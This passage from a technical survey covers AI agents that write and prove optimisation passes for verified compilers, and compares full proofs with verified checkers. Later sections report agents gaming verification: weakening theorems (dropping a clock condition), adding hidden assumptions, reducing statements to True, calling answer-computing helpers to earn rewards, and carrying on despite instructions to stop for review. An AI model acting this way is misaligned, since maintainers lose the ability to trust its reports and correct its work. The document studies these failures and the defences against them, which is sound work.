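  s = s + i; i = i + 1;
  if (!(i < n)) break;
  s = s + i; i = i + 1;
}
```

For both passes, the simulation relation has to say which source instruction each compiled instruction is a copy of. Write *origin(q)* for the source instruction that q copies. In the path-splitting example, *origin(5)* and *origin(9)* are both 5. A source state at p then corresponds to a compiled state at q under three conditions:

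- *origin(q)* is p.
- The variables and memory have the same contents.
- Wherever a suspended function would resume in the source program, the compiled program would resume at a copy of that instruction.

The proof requires that each copy in the output contain the same instruction as its original, and that each successor of a copy be a copy of the corresponding source successor. Therefore, whenever the source program steps from p to p′, the compiled program steps from a copy of p to a copy of p′, so the lock-step diagram holds.

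The proof doesn't depend on which copy of p′ comes next, so a bad policy for choosing copies can make the program too large but not incorrect. In path splitting, the pass chooses the copy based on the path taken so far. In unrolling, the end of the first copy leads to the second, and the end of the second leads back to the first. According to Wang and colleagues, Astra could use the same proof for both passes because it covers any policy for choosing the next copy.

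### Swapping two instructions

Astra's scheduling pass exchanges neighbouring instructions when this is likely to reduce the number of registers the program needs at once. Here it exchanges an addition and a multiplication:

```
Source program               Output of the pass
1: a := x + 1,  then 2       1: b := y * 2,  then 8
                             8: a := x + 1,  then 3
2: b := y * 2,  then 3       2: b := y * 2,  then 3
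3: return a + b              3: return a + b
```

The output keeps the old instruction 2 because other parts of the program may jump to it. If the pass swapped the contents of instructions 1 and 2, a jump to instruction 2 would compute `a` instead of `b`.

When `x` is 4 and `y` is 5, the programs go through these states:

| Source state | Compiled state | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| At 1 | At 1 | All variables agree |
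| At 2, `a` = 5 | At 8, `b` = 10 | The swap is half finished |
| At 3, `a` = 5, `b` = 10 | At 3, `a` = 5, `b` = 10 | All variables agree |

In the middle row, the variables disagree, so the relation needs an extra clause. Let V be the values of all variables before the swap. In a half-finished swap, the source program has the values V with `a` updated, and the compiled program has V with `b` updated. The proof then shows that the programs agree again after the next step:

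1. The source program computes `y * 2`. It gets the same result as the compiled program did from V, because the multiplication does not read `a`.
2. The compiled program computes `x + 1`. It also gets the same result as the source program did, because the addition does not read `b`.
3. `a` and `b` are different variables, so the order of the two updates doesn't matter.

The pass checks all three conditions before it exchanges two instructions. If the second instruction were `b := a * 2`, the first condition would fail, because after the exchange the compiled program would use the old value of `a`.

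Astra's pass also moves loads from memory, which can go wrong if the address is invalid. If the second source instruction is such a load, the source program can still perform the addition, but the compiled program starts with the load and may have no step to match the addition. A proof can avoid this by having the compiled program wait during the first source step, with a measure that falls from 1 to 0. If the source program then completes the load, the compiled program can perform both instructions. If the load goes wrong instead, there is no source step to match.

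### What the campaigns establish

They show that an agent can add useful optimisations, with new proofs, to a realistic compiler. It is far less certain how much faster programs became and how much of the gain came from working in Lean.

Of the three new passes, loop unrolling reduced runtime by far the most. Wang and colleagues measured Astra's compiler after each retained change, over all 39 programs and inputs. Unrolling with four copies reduced runtime from 97.1% to 93.5% of CompCert's, the largest single improvement. Scheduling reduced it from 90.2% to 89.7% and path splitting from 92.2% to 92.1%, differences small enough that they may be noise. DeepSeek's Lean compiler did better than Astra's on the SPEC inputs without any new pass, although the two campaigns were measured separately.

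The percentages in the table of campaigns also include differences between the original CompCert and the Lean compiler that the agents started from. All three models started from the same Lean compiler, but its measured runtime was 98.2% of CompCert's in Astra's series, 96.8% in DeepSeek's and 100.4% in Kimi's. This spread is larger than several of the gains. Dividing each final result by its own starting point gives a fairer comparison:

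| Model | Reduction in runtime, Rocq | Reduction in runtime, Lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Lean still comes out ahead for every model. Most of the extra compilation time, however, came from the port. The Lean compiler already took 1.73 times as long as CompCert before Astra changed it, and 2.05 times as long afterwards.

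The comparison has other weaknesses. Each model had only one campaign per version, and the agents tuned their compilers on the programs used for the final measurement. For Astra and DeepSeek, four of the small programs had different inputs in the two versions. The agents in both DeepSeek runs found records of earlier optimisation work. They carried on despite instructions to stop for review, so they may have reused ideas from that work.

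One possible reason for Lean's advantage is that Astra could try more ideas there. With similar numbers of tokens, it produced 106 variants in Lean that passed a full build with all proofs, compared with 40 in Rocq. But easier proofs cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek and Kimi also gained more in Lean without adding a new proved pass. The Lean code may also have been easier for Astra to work with because Astra had written some of it during the port.

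### Compilers built from the beginning

Agents wrote all the passes of Solidus, the compiler in Paradigm's contest. By Paradigm's account, no human read or wrote any of its code. GPT-5.6 did most of the work, the specialised prover Aristotle handled some of the hardest proofs, and Claude Fable 5 helped with the final steps. The project took more than 1,700 agent hours and would have cost about $150,000 at standard prices.

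For their semantics, the agents used a slightly modified version of the definitions of Yul and the Ethereum machine described in Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026). Nethermind had tested the original definitions against Ethereum's official test suite.

People had to decide which changes to the specification were acceptable, and they also had to help structure the overall proof, especially for calls to other contracts. The agents spent days trying to prove that the source and compiled programs behave alike in every state of a concrete model of the outside world. Paradigm's developers then suggested proving that the two programs behave alike whatever the outside world does, as long as the same call always gets the same response.

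The second claim is stronger because it covers an arbitrary world, but it is easier to prove. The proof only has to show that both programs make the same calls, and the equal responses follow by assumption, whereas a proof for a concrete world has to track how each call changes other contracts. CakeML's oracle has the same advantage.

Contestants have since improved the compiler without changing the theorem. The leaderboard in Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026) lists 13 successive records by 30 July 2026, which together cut total gas by 33%, from 90.7 million to 60.8 million. It names the contestants but not their tools, so it shows how much passes can improve under the same theorem but not what AI contributed.

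Solidus cannot yet compile Solidity, the language most Ethereum programmers use. Its front end needs a semantics of Solidity, and Paradigm's proposed one still had many errors. For a second contest, Robinson's *Break the Formal Semantics* invited people to find programs that behave differently under this semantics and the standard compiler. The most successful contestant found 61 confirmed differences. Agents could already write a pass and prove it correct against this semantics, but the proof would be about a language slightly different from Solidity.

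Radix, the small language that ten agents built in a weekend, has a weaker theorem than either CompCert4Lean or Solidus. For each of its five optimisations, de Moura summarises the result as "If the original runs, the optimized runs too". In symbols, for a program s, its optimised form s′, a starting state σ and a result r:

(s, σ) ⇓ r ⟹ (s′, σ) ⇓ r

Here ⇓ means the program finishes with that result. Like the theorem for CertiCoq's ANF pass, this one does not cover programs that run forever. The agents also proved that the language is deterministic, so a program that finishes has exactly the same result after optimisation.

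In one place, the agents were stricter than this theorem requires. They did not replace `e * 0` with 0, because computing `e` might fail, for instance by reading past the end of an array. The theorem would have allowed the replacement for whole numbers, because if `e` fails, the original program does not finish and the theorem requires nothing.

### Passes made easier to prove

An agent that controls both the pass and the proof can save effort by making the pass do less. Rinard (2026) reports seeing this repeatedly in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*. He supervised Claude Opus 4.7 as it wrote three standard optimisations and proved them correct for Axon, his compiler for a simple Fortran-like language.

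| Optimisation | Agent's active time | Tokens written | Lines of code added | Lines of proof added | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 5 h 58 min | 12.3 million | 549 | 4,348 | 21 |
| Extending it to remove unused assignments | 8 h 11 min | 16.4 million | 734 | 8,158 | 37 |
| Computing constants | 9 h 40 min | 17.9 million | 1,079 | 6,131 | 59 |

The agent added between 6 and 11 lines of proof for each line of code. In CompCert, the ratio for constant propagation and common subexpression elimination was 1.9, so the agent's proofs are long even for compiler verification.

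The pass that deletes unused assignments is an example of reduced scope. Suppose a program computes `t = a + 1` and then `u = t * 2`, and nothing uses `u`. The proved pass deletes the second assignment but keeps the first, because the second reads `t`. An unproved version written by the same agent deletes both. Rinard got the same result from the proved pass by running it repeatedly until nothing changed.

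The agent also chose algorithms and data structures that were easy to reason about but slow. On the largest of 24 test programs, the proved pass for constants took almost four times as long as the entire compilation without optimisations. None of the three passes made the compiled programs measurably faster, which Rinard expected because such passes mainly help when a compiler combines them with others.

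The agents in both projects took about the same time, although they worked in very different compilers. Rinard's three passes took just under 24 hours in total, and Astra added its three passes to CompCert4Lean in a 24-hour campaign. But Rinard wrote 117 prompts, while Astra worked alone and also made several other improvements. Astra's model was newer, and Astra could use the lemmas about memory, function calls and program analysis already in CompCert4Lean.

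Only Solidus reports a cost, which works out at about $88 per agent hour. At that rate, 24 hours would cost about $2,100, but this is a very rough guide to the cost of three further passes because the models and their prices differ. Most of the expense also goes into what has to exist first, which took ten weeks of agent time for Solidus and 83.5 billion tokens plus years of human work for CompCert4Lean.

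For some passes, conventional software may be able to find the proof without a language model. *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) describes a tool that proves a compiler correct without hints from the programmer, even if the tool has never processed the compiler's language. It uses e-graphs, data structures that compactly store many equivalent ways of writing an expression. If such a tool could prove a pass correct, the agent that wrote the pass would not have to write the proof, and would have less reason to simplify the pass to make the proof easier.

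## When is a verified checker cheaper than proving the pass?

A proof of a pass covers every program that the pass may receive. A single compilation needs less, because the output only has to be right for the program that the user is compiling. A compiler writer can therefore leave the pass unproved, run a second program that compares its input with its output every time, and prove only the second program correct. For an optimisation within RTL, this verified checker is a function `check` with the theorem

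```
check p tp = true  ⟹  forward_simulation (RTL.semantics p) (RTL.semantics tp)
```

The author then wraps the unproved pass, here called `untrusted`:

```
transf_program p =
  let tp = untrusted p in
  if check p tp then OK tp else Error
```

The wrapped pass meets the same contract as a proved one because it returns a program only if the check succeeds. Anyone can write `untrusted`, in any language, and change it without revising any proofs. This method is usually called translation validation. Rinard calls it credible compilation when the pass also supplies a certificate, which is a list of claims about how the two programs correspond.

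### CompCert's register allocator

RTL programs can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers. Finding a good assignment of variables to registers takes a search guided by rules of thumb, while checking one takes a single analysis of the program. The following function receives its arguments in registers R1 and R2:

```
Source function f(a, b)       Output of the allocator
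1: c := a + b,  then 2        1: R1 := R1 + R2,  then 2
2: d := c * b,  then 3        2: R1 := R1 * R2,  then 3
3: return d                   3: return R1
```

A checker can start at the end and work out what each register has to contain before each instruction:

| Before instruction | Required |
|---|---|
| 3 | d = R1 |
| 2 | c = R1, b = R2 |
| 1 | a = R1, b = R2 |

The last row matches the registers in which the arguments arrive, so the checker accepts the output. If the allocator had put `c` in R2 instead, its output would be `R2 := R1 + R2` followed by `R1 := R2 * R2`, which computes c * c. Before instruction 2, the checker would require both c = R2 and b = R2. But instruction 1 would have overwritten R2 with `c`, so nothing would guarantee b = R2, and the checker would reject the output.

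The required equations are a simulation relation for this one program. The checker's proof, which is done only once, shows that execution preserves any equations that pass the test.

In Leroy's 2009 version of CompCert, unproved code chose the registers and proved code did the rest of the pass. A later checker by Rideau and Leroy allowed the entire translation from RTL to the next language to go unproved. In 2010, Blazy, Robillard and Appel instead proved an algorithm for choosing registers. Their proof is 4,800 lines long, about three times the 1,539 lines Leroy needed for the whole pass with a checked choice. Proving the algorithm removed the risk that compilation stops because unproved code finds no assignment that passes the check.

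Wang and colleagues kept a checked allocator in their Lean port of CompCert. GPT-6 Astra's changes there included new allocation heuristics, which an agent can try freely when a checker verifies the resulting allocations.

### Checkers for code that moves

Instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor waits less, also relies on search. Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal verification of translation validators*, proved checkers for two kinds of scheduling. Monniaux (2023), in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, describes a later scheduler for CompCert that needs no proof. A proved check runs the original and the reordered code symbolically, which means that it computes formulas instead of numbers. Take the two instructions that Astra's scheduling pass exchanged:

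| Order | Final `a` | Final `b` |
|---|---|---|
| `a := x + 1`, then `b := y * 2` | x₀ + 1 | y₀ * 2 |
| `b := y * 2`, then `a := x + 1` | x₀ + 1 | y₀ * 2 |

Here x₀ and y₀ are the values before the code runs. The formulas agree, so the order doesn't matter. Astra's proof covers swapping two neighbouring instructions, whereas this kind of check also accepts larger rearrangements. The check must also compare the operations that can fail, because a scheduler could insert a division by zero and then overwrite its result, leaving the final values unchanged.

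Lazy code motion is harder to check because it moves computations across loops. It avoids computing an expression twice by computing it earlier and storing the result. In this example the move is wrong:

```c
while (i != 0) { i = i - 2; }
r = 10 / n;
```

If `i` is 1 and `n` is 0, the program loops forever without error, because an odd number minus 2 is still odd. If the pass moves the division in front of the loop, the program goes wrong immediately. In *Verified validation of Lazy Code Motion* (2009), Tristan and Leroy therefore gave their checker a specific test for such moves. In 2010 they added a checker for software pipelining, which overlaps successive iterations of a loop.

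Unproved passes may still need changes before a checker can accept their output. *Lazy Code Transformations in a Formally Verified Compiler* combines lazy code motion with an optimisation that replaces slow operations with faster ones. Its OCaml code also gives the checker hints about what is true at each point in the program, and the optimisation algorithms needed changes to produce these hints.

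### Axon: proofs for translation, certificates for optimisation

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that uses both methods. Claude Code wrote the compiler, which handles a simple array language, in Lean in 34 days. Two translation phases have simulation proofs. One turns nested source code into three-address code, in which each instruction performs a single operation, and the other turns that into ARM assembly. All nine optimisations work on the three-address code and produce certificates.

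A certificate for constant propagation could support the replacement of `y := x * 4` with `y := 12` by claiming:

- The new instruction corresponds to the old one.
- Before the old instruction, x = 3.
- At corresponding points, all variables have the same values in both programs.

The checker confirms that every path to the instruction establishes x = 3 and that 3 * 4 is 12. The check does not depend on how the pass discovered the value of x. The optimisations can even contain Lean functions that Lean cannot prove anything about.

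Three kinds of theorem cover the path from the source syntax tree to assembly:

- **Refinement.** Every behaviour of the assembly program is one that the source program can have. If the program halts, the source variables and arrays have the same values.
- **Characterisation.** The assembly program can only halt, stop with a division-by-zero error, stop with an array-bounds error, or run for ever.
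- **Totality.** The compiler produces an assembly program for every well-formed source program.

The division between proofs and certificates makes totality possible. If a certificate fails, Axon discards the optimisation and continues with the previous program. If a translation into assembly were rejected, there would be no earlier assembly program to fall back on. Axon treats register allocation as an optional optimisation too, by giving some variables in three-address code the names of machine registers. A failed allocation therefore makes the compiled program slower, while in CompCert it stops the compilation.

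The finished compiler has 38,188 lines of Lean, without comments and blank lines. Theorems and their proofs make up 30,997 of them. Rinard gives these approximate sizes for individual components:

| Component | Lines | Basis for trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimisations, half of it code that generates certificates | 1,350 | The checker, at each compilation |
| Certificate checker | 1,000 | A proof of more than 4,500 lines |
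| Semantics of the source language | 200 | Reading |
| Semantics of assembly | 500 | Reading |
| Parser | 650 | Reading and tests |
| Assembly printer | 580 | Reading and tests |

The agent spent almost all its time searching for proofs. Optimisations and failed certificate checks took negligible time by comparison. The agent wrote the certificate generators without help, except for the one that moves constant assignments out of loops, which needed several hints and a long debugging session. Because proofs took so long, new features usually came before their proofs, and the compiler was unverified for most of the project.

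With the checker in place, the agent changed register allocation without changing any proof. It proposed a new rule for deciding which variables to keep on the stack and wrote the code within minutes. The change took less than an hour, including testing, and made programs up to 1.85 times as fast.

### The same optimisations, checked and proved

The three proved optimisations that Rinard's agent later wrote for Axon were half of an experiment. The agent had first written the same optimisations with certificates, which allows a direct comparison of the effort:

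| Task | Active time with certificates | Active time with a full proof | Prompts with certificates | Prompts with a full proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 1 | 21 |
| Extending it to unused assignments | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 7 | 37 |
| Computing constants | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 15 | 59 |
| Updating the checker and its proof | 3 h 55 min | – | 24 | – |

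Without the last row, full proofs took 8 to 20 times as long. With it, the total is about 6.5 hours against 24. Rinard regards the updates as general infrastructure because later optimisations also benefit from them, but the time spent on them still counts towards these three optimisations.

The table leaves out the initial work of building the checker, which already existed. Its proof of about 4,500 lines is roughly as long as the 4,348 lines that the agent added to prove the removal of unreachable code. The updates added another 791 lines. The three full proofs added 18,637 lines in total, so by this measure the checker had saved more work than it required by the second optimisation. Lines are only a rough guide to effort, and these figures all come from one supervisor working with one model on one small language.

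### What each compilation pays

A proof adds nothing to compile time, whereas a checker runs every time a program is compiled. In Axon, checking took about 90% or more of the time spent on simple optimisations, about 30% for deleting unused assignments, and less than 2% for register allocation, the most complex of these passes.

The proved passes avoid this cost, but their simpler algorithms are slow. Rinard's times for computing constants, in milliseconds, show both effects:

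| Program | Proved pass | Unproved pass | Generating the certificate | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First difference (small) | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.78 |
| 2D hydrodynamics (large) | 4,127 | 25 | 4 | 401 |

With checking time included, the version with certificates was faster than the proved version on 11 of the 24 test programs. For the pass that removes unreachable code and unused assignments, it was faster on only one program. A better algorithm would speed up a proved pass, but the agent would have to revise the proof.

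### What a rejection means

If a pass must be proved correct, a mistake in it blocks the proof before anyone uses the pass. With a checker instead, the mistake appears only when a user compiles a program that triggers it. If the compiler then falls back to the unoptimised program, the user may notice only that the program is slow. The maintainers therefore have to count rejections on a collection of real programs, as Rinard did by telling the agent to make sure every certificate passed on the benchmarks.

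With a checker, an incorrect pass can still be useful. An early version of Axon's loop optimisation assumed that a variable assigned a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout the loop. This is false if the loop assigns `x = 3` and later `x = 5`, and the checker rejected such cases. It accepted the many loops that assign only one constant to each variable, where the optimisation was correct. A proof of the whole pass would have failed because of the rare case.

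The checker may also reject correct output. Axon's checker initially supported comparisons with a variable on the left, such as `i < 10`, but not those with a constant on the left, such as `10 > i`. The loop optimisation produced the unsupported form, so the checker rejected its correct certificates. The agent had to generalise the checker and then repair its proof, which was one of the harder updates in the project.

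Rejection can be a serious problem for tools that receive no certificate. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* reports that Alive2, the automatic checker for LLVM code, accepts only 38.2% of the test programs for LLM-Vectorizer, a tool that rewrites loops with a language model. This figure alone does not show how many of the other rewrites were wrong.

### Lazy code motion with a full proof

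Rinard expected the gap in effort to be wider for difficult optimisations such as lazy code motion. An agent has nevertheless proved that one too. Rinard (2026), in *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler*, describes full Lean proofs by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 for lazy code motion and partial dead code elimination. The latter moves an assignment to the paths that need it:

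```c
x = a + b;              if (c) {
if (c) r = x;             x = a + b;
                          r = x;
                        }
```

Only `r` matters at the end. The simulation relation for `x` depends on what the program will do later:

- If the program will still read `x` and the moved assignment lies ahead, the source value of `x` equals `a + b` in the compiled program.
- If the program will still read `x` and no assignment to it is on the move, `x` has the same value in both programs.
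- If the program will not read `x` again, its values may differ.

Rinard therefore adds prophecy variables to the semantics. These hold predictions, such as "the program will still read `x`", which later steps confirm. History variables record which assignments are being moved. With both kinds of variable, the agent could use ordinary forward simulations for optimisations that depend on what the program does later.

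The theorem for partial dead code elimination does not guarantee that the pass preserves errors, since the pass may move a division by zero onto a path that the program does not take. CompCert's theorem would allow this. The theorem for lazy code motion guarantees that the pass preserves results and errors but not divergence, because the pass may put a failing division in front of an infinite loop. Tristan and Leroy's 2009 checker rejects this mistake, so in this case the full proof guarantees less than the checker does.

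The proofs also establish that, in every execution that halts, the program after lazy code motion evaluates each expression at most as often as it would under any other safe placement. A checker that only tests whether the program's meaning is preserved does not establish this, and would accept a pass that moved nothing. The proofs show that an agent can prove such passes correct, but Rinard does not report their size or how long they took, so they do not show that proving a pass takes less effort than checking its output.

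### Which passes suit which method

A full proof suits translations between languages. They rarely change once written, their proofs consist largely of routine cases, and if a check failed, the compiler would have no earlier program to fall back on. A full proof also suits small, stable optimisations if users compile often, because the check can take far longer than the optimisation itself.

A checker suits passes that search for their output, such as register allocation, scheduling and software pipelining. Checking the result is much easier than proving the search correct, and developers keep adjusting the rules that guide the search. A checker is even more worthwhile if several optimisations can share one certificate format, as in Axon. For a single simple optimisation, writing a new checker and proving it correct may take as much work as proving the pass.

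Sometimes an author can make a difficult pass easier to verify by splitting it, as Monniaux and Six did to move computations out of loops. Rinard recommends certificates while an optimisation is still changing, and a full proof once its design has settled. This order also lets agents find out whether the optimisation makes programs faster before they spend hours on its proof.

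## How can an accepted proof fail to show that the pass is correct?

A proved pass and a verified checker both depend on a theorem that the kernel has accepted. Even if the kernel has no faults, the theorem's statement may be weaker than the maintainers think, or it may hold for a reason unrelated to the pass. Agents have produced both kinds of theorem in real compiler projects.

### A weaker conclusion

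The agent that worked on CertiCoq's ANF pass got stuck on programs that run forever. The theorem it was supposed to prove has this form:

source times out with clock c ⟹ there is a c′ ≥ c such that the compiled program times out with clock c′

This is false for the ANF pass, which can make programs take fewer steps. Paraskevopoulou reports that the agent removed the condition c′ ≥ c and filled in 0 for c′. Every program times out with clock 0, so the new theorem holds for any pass at all, including one that turns an infinite loop into a program that returns immediately:

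| Clock | Source program | Output of the faulty pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Timeout | Timeout |
| 10 | Timeout | Finishes |

For c = 10, the intended theorem requires a timeout with a clock of at least 10, but the faulty output has no such timeout. Its timeout at clock 0 satisfies the weakened theorem.

The change was discovered during the proof of the whole-program theorem. Proving a later theorem reveals a weakened lemma if the proof needs the missing part. No later proof can reveal a weakness in the final theorem, so someone has to compare its statement with the intended one.

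Agents that prove mathematical theorems behave similarly. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for open problems in mathematics, reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier, restricted the domain or proved a special case, and presented the result as the original theorem. In a theorem about a compiler pass, changing a quantifier could turn "for every program" into "for some program".

The usual defence is to freeze the statements before the proofs are started. In the CompCert port, Wang and colleagues accepted a proof only if its statement matched the recorded one exactly and existing definitions were unchanged. An agent that suspected a mistake in a definition had to send the definition back for review.

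Freezing the theorem statement doesn't help if the statement is too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned rewards for programs that an automatic verifier accepted. The verifier worked correctly, but some specifications required too little, and others came with helper functions that already computed the answer, so the model just called them. A frozen statement may also cover too few cases. *Pre-QED* (2026) warns of "verified" labels on libraries whose theorem covers only one sequence of calls. It proposes theorems about a test program that turns its input into any legal sequence of calls, so that one proof covers every well-behaved user of the library.

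### Extra assumptions

According to Rinard, when a proof became difficult, the agent that wrote Axon often weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions to the statement, or left part of the proof as `sorry` and argued that this was acceptable.

Added assumptions are easy to overlook because the proof is complete and the list of axioms looks clean. Take the faulty pass that replaces `x / 2` with `x >> 1`, which gives the wrong result for odd negative numbers. An agent could prove this theorem about it:

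```
for all RTL programs p and tp,
  NeverHalvesNegatives p   and   transf_program p = OK tp
    ⟹ forward_simulation (RTL.semantics p) (RTL.semantics tp)
```

An accepted theorem can be true but have assumptions that exclude the programs the pass breaks. An agent can also hide a gap in the proof by turning a lemma it cannot prove into an assumption of the theorem. This removes the `sorry` that stood in for the missing proof, so the proof checker no longer gives a warning.

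Some extra assumptions are legitimate. Axon's agent sometimes spent a long time trying to prove properties of three-address code that were false or very hard to prove. The solution was often to add a check to an earlier phase or to the certificate checker, for example by recording the types of the compiler's temporary variables. Later theorems could then assume the property because the compiler had checked it. A reviewer therefore has to find which check or theorem guarantees each assumption.

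A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other. The theorem is then true whatever its conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes this mistake in a formalised statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, taken from a reference work on mathematical functions. The statement passed a faithfulness check that translated it back into ordinary language. Only a review of the proof revealed the contradiction between the assumption that the list of zeros was complete and the assumption about their order.

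The project now tests for this automatically. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, and the likely cause is a contradiction among the assumptions. The test does not detect a contradiction if the proof follows the usual argument without using it.

### Axioms

Wang and colleagues listed the axioms behind 75,348 declarations in their port and found only Lean's three standard ones. VerifiedJS, the unfinished JavaScript compiler from Basis, had 17 unproved axioms in addition to the holes in its proofs.

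A list of the axioms a proof uses cannot show whether they are true. Axon has six, all about floating-point arithmetic. They state that operations in the source language and on the machine are identical, and that addition gives the same result in either order. The second claim is plausible for ordinary numbers, but when both operands are NaN, the special value for undefined results, the bits of the sum may depend on their order. Whether the axiom is acceptable therefore depends on whether an Axon program can observe those bits, which a person has to determine by reading the semantics.

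### A semantics without behaviours

VerifiedJS also had a semantics under which no program had any behaviour. A small mistake can cause this. Suppose a semantics defines termination as returning with an empty call stack. Every execution starts with an entry for `main` on the stack, but the author forgot the rule that removes it, so no program ever terminates. If the semantics describes only terminating programs, the source program has no behaviours, and forward simulation holds trivially for any compiled program. The theorem and proof both look right because the mistake is in a definition several files away.

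CompCert rules out this case by proving that every program has at least one behaviour, but a missing rule can still weaken its theorem in a similar way. A program that needs the missing rule gets stuck, which CompCert treats as going wrong, and the theorem guarantees nothing after that point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tests would detect a rule in the Lean semantics of C that made too many programs undefined.

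The opposite mistake is a source semantics that permits too much. If every program may do anything, every compiled program refines it.

Proving the exact behaviour of a few small programs catches all three mistakes, at least for the features those programs use. For `print(1); return 0;`, the author would prove that the program prints 1 and terminates with exit code 0, and that it has no other behaviour. The first part shows that the relation between programs and behaviours is not empty, and the second shows that it does not allow behaviours the program should not have.

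If the semantics is executable, a computer can run it on many more programs, as Nethermind did with its Ethereum semantics. Wang and colleagues could do this only for parts of theirs, and never ran the semantics of C or assembly as a whole. They ran 202 functions from the Lean specification, such as integer operations and type conversions, on 37.4 million inputs, and the results matched CompCert's bit for bit. For several floating-point operations, this match is the only evidence that the two specifications agree.

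### Statements reduced to True

The largest documented case comes from the first audit of the CompCert port. Agents had translated the definitions and theorem statements, and the project built without errors. The reviewing agents then found 1,091 statements that consisted only of `True`, a proposition anyone can prove in one step. They also found that the main build file imported none of the translated modules, so the successful build had compiled only that file.

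Either mistake is easy to detect once somebody looks for it. *Beyond LLM Judge* includes a check that flags a theorem if a standard one-step proof can prove it, which would catch a theorem that only states `True`. A maintainer can test the build by putting a deliberate error in one of the modules and confirming that the build fails.

The expert tentatively suggested repairing this by replacing each `True` with `sorry`, which in Lean can stand for a proposition as well as for a proof. This would have left the project with theorems with unknown statements. An agent pointed out that workers should restore the exact statements and leave only the proofs missing.

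A milder version of the mistake appeared in a later review. CompCert's library has a relation for "the list contains an element equivalent to x", defined by two rules, one for the head of the list and one for the tail. A separate lemma proves that this is the same as "some element of the list is equivalent to x". The translation used the second description as the definition, so the lemma became true by definition. This introduced nothing false, but it removed the two rules that later proofs needed, so the agents restored the original definition.

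### Missing premises

A translated statement can also be too strong. One theorem in the port concerns floating-point formats with a given precision (number of binary digits) and a maximum exponent. It states that every number in standard form below 2^(maximum exponent) passes a test for fitting the format. The original assumes the precision is positive and smaller than the maximum exponent. The translation lost both assumptions because they were declared for a whole section of the file, and Lean keeps only the assumptions that the statement mentions.

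The agents found a counterexample, which the kernel checked:

- The precision is 2 and the maximum exponent is 1.
- The number is 1 × 2⁰ = 1, which is below 2¹ = 2.
- The test requires the exponent to be at most 1 − 2 = −1, but it is 0.

This mistake makes the statement false, so it cannot lead to an accepted proof. But an agent may keep trying until it finds something else to weaken. Wang and colleagues therefore allow a frozen statement to be reopened when there is a checked counterexample, but not just because a long series of attempts has failed.

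### Deliberately broken passes

A maintainer can test a correctness theorem in the same way as a test suite, by giving it a broken pass that it should reject. The maintainer writes the pass, picks a program that it miscompiles, and proves that no forward simulation exists between that program and the pass's output. If the semantics is empty, this proof is impossible, and the broken pass can be proved correct.

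Each broken pass tests for particular weaknesses:

- A pass that deletes calls to `print` reveals whether the theorem compares events.
- A pass that replaces infinite loops with `return 0` would have exposed the missing clock condition in the CertiCoq project.
- A pass that halves negative numbers with a shift would expose an assumption that excludes them.

Wang and colleagues also altered passes, to test whether their comparison of intermediate code between the two compilers could detect a translation error. They altered one of six RTL passes or the translation into RTL in each version, then compiled 180 programs with it. The comparison detected every altered pass, on between 27 and 179 of the programs, and always at the right stage. They did not alter the pass for tail calls.

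Several of the altered passes only optimised less, for instance by forgetting, after any write, all values previously read from memory. The compiled programs were still correct, and no proof had to change. Comparing a port with the original compiler can therefore reveal mistakes that neither a correctness theorem nor a test of program output would. The author of a new pass has no original compiler to compare with.

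### The cost of checking statements

In the CompCert port, reviewing and repairing definitions and statements used more than twice as many tokens as the automatic reconstruction of proofs. The following shares come from the token counts that Wang and colleagues recorded, which are incomplete:

| Work | Tokens, billions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and testing risky design choices | 9.1 | 10.9% |
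| Translating definitions and statements | 2.2 | 2.6% |
| Reviewing and repairing them | 49.0 | 58.6% |
| Reconstructing proofs automatically | 22.1 | 26.5% |
| Finishing proofs with the expert's guidance | 0.7 | 0.9% |
| Building and testing the toolchain | 0.4 | 0.5% |

The agents completed eleven broad rounds of review. The number of units with critical findings peaked at 104 of about 166 and fell to one in the last round. In the third round, the agents found the last mistake whose repair affected much of the project, so Wang and colleagues think they could have stopped earlier. But in all eleven rounds, the agents missed the lost floating-point assumptions and a faulty number conversion, which were found only when agents tried to prove the theorems.

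Adding a pass to an existing compiler should take far less work, because the semantics and the theorem are already there. Most of the statements in the port were lemmas inside the compiler. If one of them is too weak, the whole-compiler theorem cannot be proved from it, so the guarantee is not at risk. The review mainly prevented agents from building thousands of proofs on definitions that would later have to change. For the guarantee to hold, only the final theorem, its axioms and the definitions it mentions have to be right.

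### Who has to read what

Rinard holds that proofs remove any need to examine verified code, and he examined none of Axon's. He scanned the unverified parts, including the semantics, and found them "broadly plausibly correct" but did not audit them rigorously. In *Paper*, a post to the newsgroup comp.compilers, Levine (2026) called it "a wee bit aggressive" to claim that AI-written proofs make testing unnecessary. But Rinard does recommend tests for unverified code and for assumptions about the machine, and a test found Axon's mistake with the reserved register x18.

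Paraskevopoulou considers careful human review of both statements and proofs essential. The kernel already checks that a proof is valid, but reading the proof can reveal that the statement is wrong. A reader may not notice that c′ ≥ c is missing from a long theorem, but a proof that fills in 0 for the clock is suspicious. The contradiction about the Fresnel zeros was also found through the proof.

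At Paradigm, people kept control of changes to Solidus's specification, but none of them read its code. If that code includes the Lean definitions, they relied on the agents' descriptions to decide on those changes.

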